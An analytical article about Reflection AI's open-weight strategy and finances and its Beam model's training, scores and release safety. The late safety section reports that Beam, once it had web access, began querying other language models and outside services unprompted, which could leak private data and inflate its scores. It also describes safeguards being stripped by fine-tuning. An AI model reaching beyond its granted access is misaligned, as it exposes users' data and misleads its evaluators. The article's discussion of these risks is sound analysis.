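### Does it have to be Reflection?

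Antonoglou told Turing Post that Reflection was the only company in a position to fill the gap. That was doubtful even then, because OpenAI had released gpt-oss in August 2025, Nvidia had its Nemotron models, and the nonprofit Ai2 had published OLMo, including its training data. Since then, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has released Inkling, and Meta again has an open model, Muse Spark Open.

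Laskin replies that a company like OpenAI earns its money from closed models, so an open one can never be its first priority, and it will not give away anything that competes with its main product. Open models will keep improving, he argues, only if the company that makes them depends on them for its income. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to open models but a much weaker one to doubt Nvidia's, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and so gains when good models are free.

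### What Reflection publishes and what it sells

Laskin uses "open" to mean that Reflection publishes the weights. The company has also promised to publish research and the software for running its models. Turing Post reports that Laskin told TechCrunch it would mostly keep its datasets and full training pipelines private. This puts Reflection closer to Meta or to Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, than to Ai2.

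The difference affects his security argument. A customer with the weights can test the model, modify it and refuse updates, but can't inspect the training data or repeat the training. A foreign government worried about hidden behaviour in an American model therefore has to trust the developer about anything testing can't detect, much as an American agency does with a Chinese model.

Laskin expects revenue from large companies that build on Reflection's models and from governments that want AI systems under national control (often called sovereign AI). Reflection would give away the model and charge for customising it, evaluating it and building agents with it. TBPN Digest compares the plan to that of Red Hat, which built its business on support for Linux. According to TBPN Digest, Laskin sees two main kinds of corporate customer, those that find closed models good but too expensive and those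 with specialised data that closed models were never trained on.

However, any cloud company can host the same weights without having paid to train them. Reflection can answer that it knows its model best, and its private training methods give it an advantage in adapting the model for customers. But it would have to sell a great deal of this work. FutureSearch forecasts revenue at an annual rate of $60 million by the end of 2027, with a range of $5 million to $380 million. Reflection's largest computing contract alone costs $150 million a month, so a year's revenue at the $60 million rate would cover about 12 days of it.

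Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, strongly supports open models but says he does not know how to fund them. A company can give away a model to sell something else, as Nvidia does to sell chips. Lambert thinks this strategy starts to fail as the cost of a model rises from a hundred million dollars towards a trillion.

Antonoglou's best reply is that Chinese labs have released open models and succeeded commercially. Turing Post objects that those labs have large domestic platforms and more government support, and can go public more easily. Mistral may be a fairer comparison. FutureSearch puts Mistral's annual revenue at roughly $312 million after two and a half years. That shows real demand for a Western supplier of open models, but it would cover only about two months of Reflection's computing bill.

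### Welcome and criticism

The Trump administration liked the plan. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, welcomed the 2025 funding round. He said that part of the world market would prefer the cost and control that open models offer, and that the United States should win that part too. In August 2026 the White House exempted American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch.

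Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, also called the funding good news but said Reflection would now have to share models and datasets quickly, as the leading open labs do. Five months later, Turing Post found no models or datasets on Reflection's Hugging Face page. The first weights, Beam's, appeared on 16 October 2026, a year after the announcement. Reflection could fairly say that a new lab cannot pretrain a large model in a few months, and that its main computing capacity became available only in June. But its Chinese rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 and had replaced it by August.

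Others object to describing open models as a race between nations. AI Proem presents an interview with Lambert about his visit to China as an attempt to look past "simplistic narratives about subsidies, copying, or geopolitics". The race metaphor fits open weights especially poorly because anyone can use the models each side publishes, so an American start-up that builds on a Chinese model gains from China's progress.

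Laskin's best answer, which he gave to Kosner, is that he wants a world of "multiple competing parties" in which countries and businesses have a choice. This argument doesn't require America to win, only that customers who reject Chinese models have an alternative. It is easier to defend than one based on a contest over the global standard, but it is also less specific to America, since a strong French model would serve many customers just as well.

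### The bills and the Nvidia talks

In April 2026, Laskin confirmed that Reflection was valued at $25 billion before new investment. Turing Post puts the funding round at a reported $2.5 billion. In May, Reflection agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy for a research programme across 17 national laboratories, and to the Department of War for its classified networks. FutureSearch describes Reflection's government and sovereign deals as "all memoranda, none priced".

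In June, Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia chips in a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, for up to $6.3 billion through 2029. In July it agreed to buy another $1 billion of capacity from the cloud company Nebius. It had raised about $4.6 billion, so it can't complete the SpaceX contract without new money. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, which limits Reflection's debts but also means it could lose the chips at short notice. Reflection urges others not to depend on a landlord, but it depends heavily on SpaceX, which develops AI models of its own.

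On 10 October, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. Riley and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, write that Nvidia could buy the company, raise its stake, supply more computing power, or hire the staff and license the technology. The last option, known as an acquihire, would probably avoid a long regulatory review. Bloomberg's source mentioned only investment or computing power and said the two sides had not agreed terms. The Financial Times said a deal could come within weeks, but none had become public by early December.

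Customers who already have Beam's weights would keep them after a sale to Nvidia, but they would depend on Nvidia for later versions, and Nvidia could decide which chips those versions ran on best. Laskin's warning about DeepSeek and Huawei would then apply to his own models, though many American buyers would mind Nvidia's influence less than Huawei's.

More seriously, an acquihire would reduce the choice Laskin says he wants. Nvidia already makes Nemotron, the most used American open model, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. With Reflection, it would control two of the main American developers of open models and the site where most people find such models. The deal might also attract the attention of the Justice Department, which is investigating whether Nvidia structured a similar deal with the chip company Groq to avoid antitrust review.

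## How good is Beam, and was it safe to release?

Beam is a language model for coding and other agent tasks. Reflection announced it on 5 October 2026 and published the weights on 16 October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, describes it as a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion, called its active parameters, for any one token. This reduces the computation per token, but a server still has to hold all the parameters in memory, which takes about 500 gigabytes at one byte each.

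The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell Beam without asking Reflection. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta released Muse Spark Open a day earlier on stricter terms. Products that use Meta's model must display its name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model as a service. Beam's customers therefore get the kind of ownership Laskin promised them. Apache 2.0 also doesn't limit what they may use the model for.

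Along with Beam's weights, Reflection published compressed versions that need less memory, code for fine-tuning the model, and settings for the software that runs it (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). It also published a small "drafter" model that writes a quick first version of the text for Beam to check, which saves computing power.

### Eight weeks of training

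*Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in under four weeks, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The RL run took another four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, so RL got at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. That split fits the case Reflection had made since its launch for scaling up RL.

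During the RL run, Beam made more than 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, across nearly a million training environments, an average of roughly a hundred attempts in each. An agent that runs code also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where its mistakes can't damage anything else. Reflection used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, counting evaluations and experiments. Marshall reports that, at its peak, the company was running 883,006 virtual processors on Google's and Amazon's clouds, in addition to the Nvidia chips.

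Runs of this size often go wrong. One common fault in RL is a slight mismatch between the software that generates the model's attempts and the software that trains the model on them, so that the model learns from behaviour that isn't quite its own. Deutscher writes that Reflection put particular effort into preventing this. It also built a system that returns training to an earlier point when it detects certain faults in the data, instead of starting again.

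Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended, according to Reflection. This fits Laskin's view that RL has no known ceiling, though four weeks of rising scores can't show how much higher they would have gone in a longer run.

Beam also got better at browsing the web during a phase of training that included no browsing tasks. This is the best evidence so far that skills from Reflection's RL carry over to other work, but the skills involved are closely related. An agent fixing a program or looking something up takes an action, reads the result and decides what to try next. Better browsing does not show that Beam also improved at less similar work, such as drafting contracts.

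### Why a penalty on length can teach a model to give up

Reflection wanted Beam to finish tasks in few tokens, so during RL it penalised the model for using unnecessary ones. Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task".

A simple version of the penalty shows why. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, minus a charge of $\lambda$ for every thousand tokens. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and uses $T$ thousand tokens, its expected reward is

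$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \lambda T$$

A model that gives up at once uses almost no tokens and gets a reward of about 0. Giving up is therefore the better choice whenever $p < \lambda T$. With a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, using 20,000 tokens on a task reduces the reward by 0.4. A model that solves the task 30% of the time has an expected reward of −0.1 if it tries, so RL will train it to stop trying. A model that solves it 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.4, so it will keep trying and look for a shorter solution. The penalty is most harmful on hard tasks, where the model most needs practice.

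Antonoglou's solution was to do a very large amount of RL. He says a model then learns to solve the task and be brief at the same time. More RL can't be enough on its own, because a model that no longer attempts the task has no successes to learn from. The penalty also has to be small enough, or start late enough, for the model to get good at the task first. Another option is to penalize token use only when an attempt succeeds.

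When asked what Beam had lost by being brief, Antonoglou said, "You don't give up anything." It would be surprising if that were true for every task, because reasoning models check their work and recover from mistakes by writing more. Comparing Beam with a copy trained without the penalty would test the claim.

### The scores

Reflection ran the tests on Beam itself and took its rivals' scores from two other companies, Artificial Analysis and DataCurve. Terminal Bench 2.1 tests work on a computer's command line, and DeepSWE 1.1 is a coding benchmark. Pogorelec gives these results:

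| Model | Terminal Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 80.1 | 44.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6 | 74.2 |

Beam and GLM-5.2 are level. Their scores differ by less than a point, which means little when different companies ran the tests. But Beam, Reflection's first model, had only caught up with a Chinese model that was three months old and no longer its developer's best. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is far ahead on both tests, by almost 30 points on DeepSWE.

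Beam compares better with other American models. According to Constantin, it scored 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, against 77.6 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. In 2024 the best agents scored in the high teens on SWE-bench. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, but it too trails the leading Chinese models on Terminal Bench.

Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of holding first place at any time before 2028. It also cites a report that Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027, so Beam may not show the best the company can do. Still, Beam is not the frontier open model that Laskin argued America needs.

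### Is Beam three to four times more efficient?

Reflection's main claim for Beam is that it matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning benchmarks with a third to a quarter of the computation. The company estimated computation with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times T$$

$N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the average number of tokens the model generates. The 2 is there because each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. If Beam writes 10,000 tokens, the estimate is

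$$2 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{4} = 4.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

A model can do well on this measure by having few active parameters, writing few tokens, or both, and the two advantages multiply. A rival with twice Beam's active parameters that wrote 17,500 tokens for the same task would need 3.5 times as much computation.

Reflection calls the result an approximate comparison and says it does not measure the cost of running the model. Pogorelec points out that the formula leaves out the overhead of serving users and the computation needed for reading the prompt and for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, and Beam accepts up to a million tokens at once.

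These omissions matter most for the agents Beam is meant to power. Suppose an agent reads 200,000 tokens of a company's code and writes 10,000 tokens. The formula counts only the writing. At the same rate per token, the reading would add about $9.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, 20 times as many as the writing. Reading takes less chip time than this suggests, because chips process a prompt faster than they generate new text and a server can store its work on the code for later questions. But for such an agent, writing fewer tokens might barely change the total.

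Customers care about the bill, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. In Marshall's example, a model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 30,000 to fix a bug costs 3 cents, while one priced at $2 that uses 10,000 costs 2 cents. Nobody could calculate this cost for Beam when it came out, because Reflection was offering its own hosted service free during a public beta and had not set a price. Muse Spark Open had a public price of $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, but Meta had not published how many tokens it needs per task.

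A bigger problem is that Reflection left DeepSeek out of its chart of scores against tokens generated. The chart covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and an older, smaller Meta model. Antonoglou says Beam compares favourably with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. He cites Artificial Analysis, which said early signs pointed to Beam being among the most token-efficient open models for its level of intelligence. That supports the general claim about efficiency, but the qualification about intelligence is important because DeepSeek's model solves many coding tasks that Beam does not, and a failed attempt is of little use however few tokens it takes. Antonoglou puts Beam in the same class as DeepSeek's "flash" models, mid-sized models for everyday work, so a buyer would most want to see Beam compared with those.

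### Are open models safer?

Reflection argues that openness makes AI safer as well as more widely available. According to the mission statement that Forlini quotes, when systems are open to inspection "more researchers can identify vulnerabilities, improve safeguards" and so make the systems more resilient over time.

Part of this is clearly right. Anyone with Beam's weights can study what happens inside the network, repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same model, and publish the result without Reflection's permission. Developers of closed models allow little of this, so outsiders mostly have to judge those models by their answers.

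The argument is weaker when it comes to fixing problems. A programmer who finds a security hole in Linux can read the faulty code, rewrite it and send everyone the correction. Beam's weights are 501 billion numbers, and researchers can only partly explain how such numbers produce a given answer, so they may find that Beam behaves dangerously without knowing what to change. If Reflection trains a corrected version, most companies will want it, but users can keep the old one, and someone who wants to misuse the model will prefer to.

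### What Reflection did before the release

In 2025 Reflection AI promised to evaluate its models' capabilities and risks before releasing them. In an early job advertisement for someone to lead this testing, Reflection called the post a "critical gatekeeper" and said every release had to meet its risk thresholds before it shipped.

When Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, the model was still going through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Selected users could try an early version through a waitlist. During these eleven days, Reflection could see how people used Beam and still change its mind about releasing the weights.

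Pogorelec reports that Reflection trained a separate model for safety and alignment from the same starting checkpoint, then combined the two through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. Reflection probably did this so that training on refusing dangerous requests wouldn't interfere with training on writing code. But imitation is never exact, so good results for the separate safety model would not show that Beam itself is safe, and the tests have to be run again on the combined model.

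The company also said it would publish its safety results with the weights and release the tests it had built. A current job advertisement, Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, refers to a published Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. It also describes the Iris Safety Evaluations, which cover more than 15 kinds of harm, including self-harm, fraud and violations of privacy. Other evaluations test whether a model could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, manipulate people, or escape its operators' control. The safety team also checks whether a model refuses too much, like the chatbot in Laskin's example that never answers anything, and whether its safeguards still work in the compressed versions. In a trial with the company Andon Labs, Beam runs a real business.

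As described, this is a serious programme that goes well beyond Laskin's 2024 definition of safety as reliability. But neither the advertisement nor Deutscher's coverage of the release gives any results, so they don't show whether Beam passed the tests. Because users can remove Beam's safeguards, the most important result is how much it could help someone cause serious harm without them. A high refusal rate would be reassuring about ordinary users but would not measure that risk.

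When Reflection gave Beam access to the web, the model began querying other language models and using online services to read text from images, though nobody had taught it to. This behaviour deserves more attention than it has had. Pogorelec calls it useful in an agent but worth logging before anyone connects Beam to a network. If a bank runs Beam on its own servers to keep its data private, Beam could still include some of that data in a question to another company's chatbot. The behaviour could also distort evaluations, since an agent that gets help from a stronger model will score better than it could alone. Customers who know about the behaviour can prevent both problems by restricting Beam's network access.

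### Weights cannot be recalled

Reflection could have cancelled the release at any time before 16 October, but people now have copies of Beam that it does not control. Laskin presents this as a benefit to the customer, and it is one for a bank that fears losing access to its model. It also means, however, that Reflection could not withdraw Beam if someone discovered next year that the model was dangerous.

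Reflection also can't make users keep its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, which can change what the model refuses to do. The job advertisement describes filters and monitoring for misuse, which can work well on Reflection's own service. Other companies that host Beam may install them too, but a malicious user with a private copy won't. The tools that Deutscher describes measure how customisation affects safeguards, which helps a well-meaning company notice that it has weakened Beam's safeguards by accident, for example while training it on insurance claims.

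Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such changes. Some simulate tampering during training so the model learns to resist it. Others leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data so the model never learns it. That is probably sturdier than training a model to withhold what it knows, but a determined user can still supply the missing material. These problems remain unsolved, as the title of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper's many contributors include researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute. Reflection AI also lists resistance to this kind of tampering among the most important research problems for open weights.

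Even so, Beam probably added little to what a malicious user could already do. Nine open models ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index, and several of them were much better at coding. But a general index does not measure whether a model can help make a weapon, and cheap tokens are attractive to anyone who wants to run thousands of agents at once. And if Reflection releases the best open model in the world, as Laskin wants, it will no longer be able to say that something more dangerous was already available.

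### The exemption from federal review

The United States has a system for checking powerful models before release, but it does not appear to have covered Beam. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, a developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before the developer shares it with trusted partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. The government uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify.

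In early August, officials briefed companies on the framework for these reviews. People who attended told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a risk to national security, but did not clearly define either condition. They also said it was not to be read as restricting open models after release. No official text is available to confirm this, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

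The exemption may not have lasted. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the administration was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the framework. The rules are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones applied when Beam came out two months later.

Supporters of the exemption say that open and closed models need different treatment. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without protecting the public equally. More specifically, Tech Brew suggests that a review achieves little if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

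That is a good argument against reviewing an open model's safeguards, but not against reviewing its capabilities. If the government finds after release that a closed model is dangerous, it can ask the developer to restrict access. With an open model, it has to act before the weights are released. A 30-day test of what a model can do without its safeguards would therefore be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one.

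According to Fortune (2026), some people have noted that the exclusion could benefit companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Reflection is one of those companies, but it also wants government customers, and a successful federal review would help it win them. Its job advertisement mentions working with outside evaluators and government safety institutes, so it may be able to get similar testing another way.

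The exemption probably made little difference for Beam. The review was voluntary, and Beam, which ranked tenth among open models, might not have counted as state of the art. The exemption will matter more for the larger model that Reflection reportedly plans for early 2027, particularly if it comes close to the frontier.
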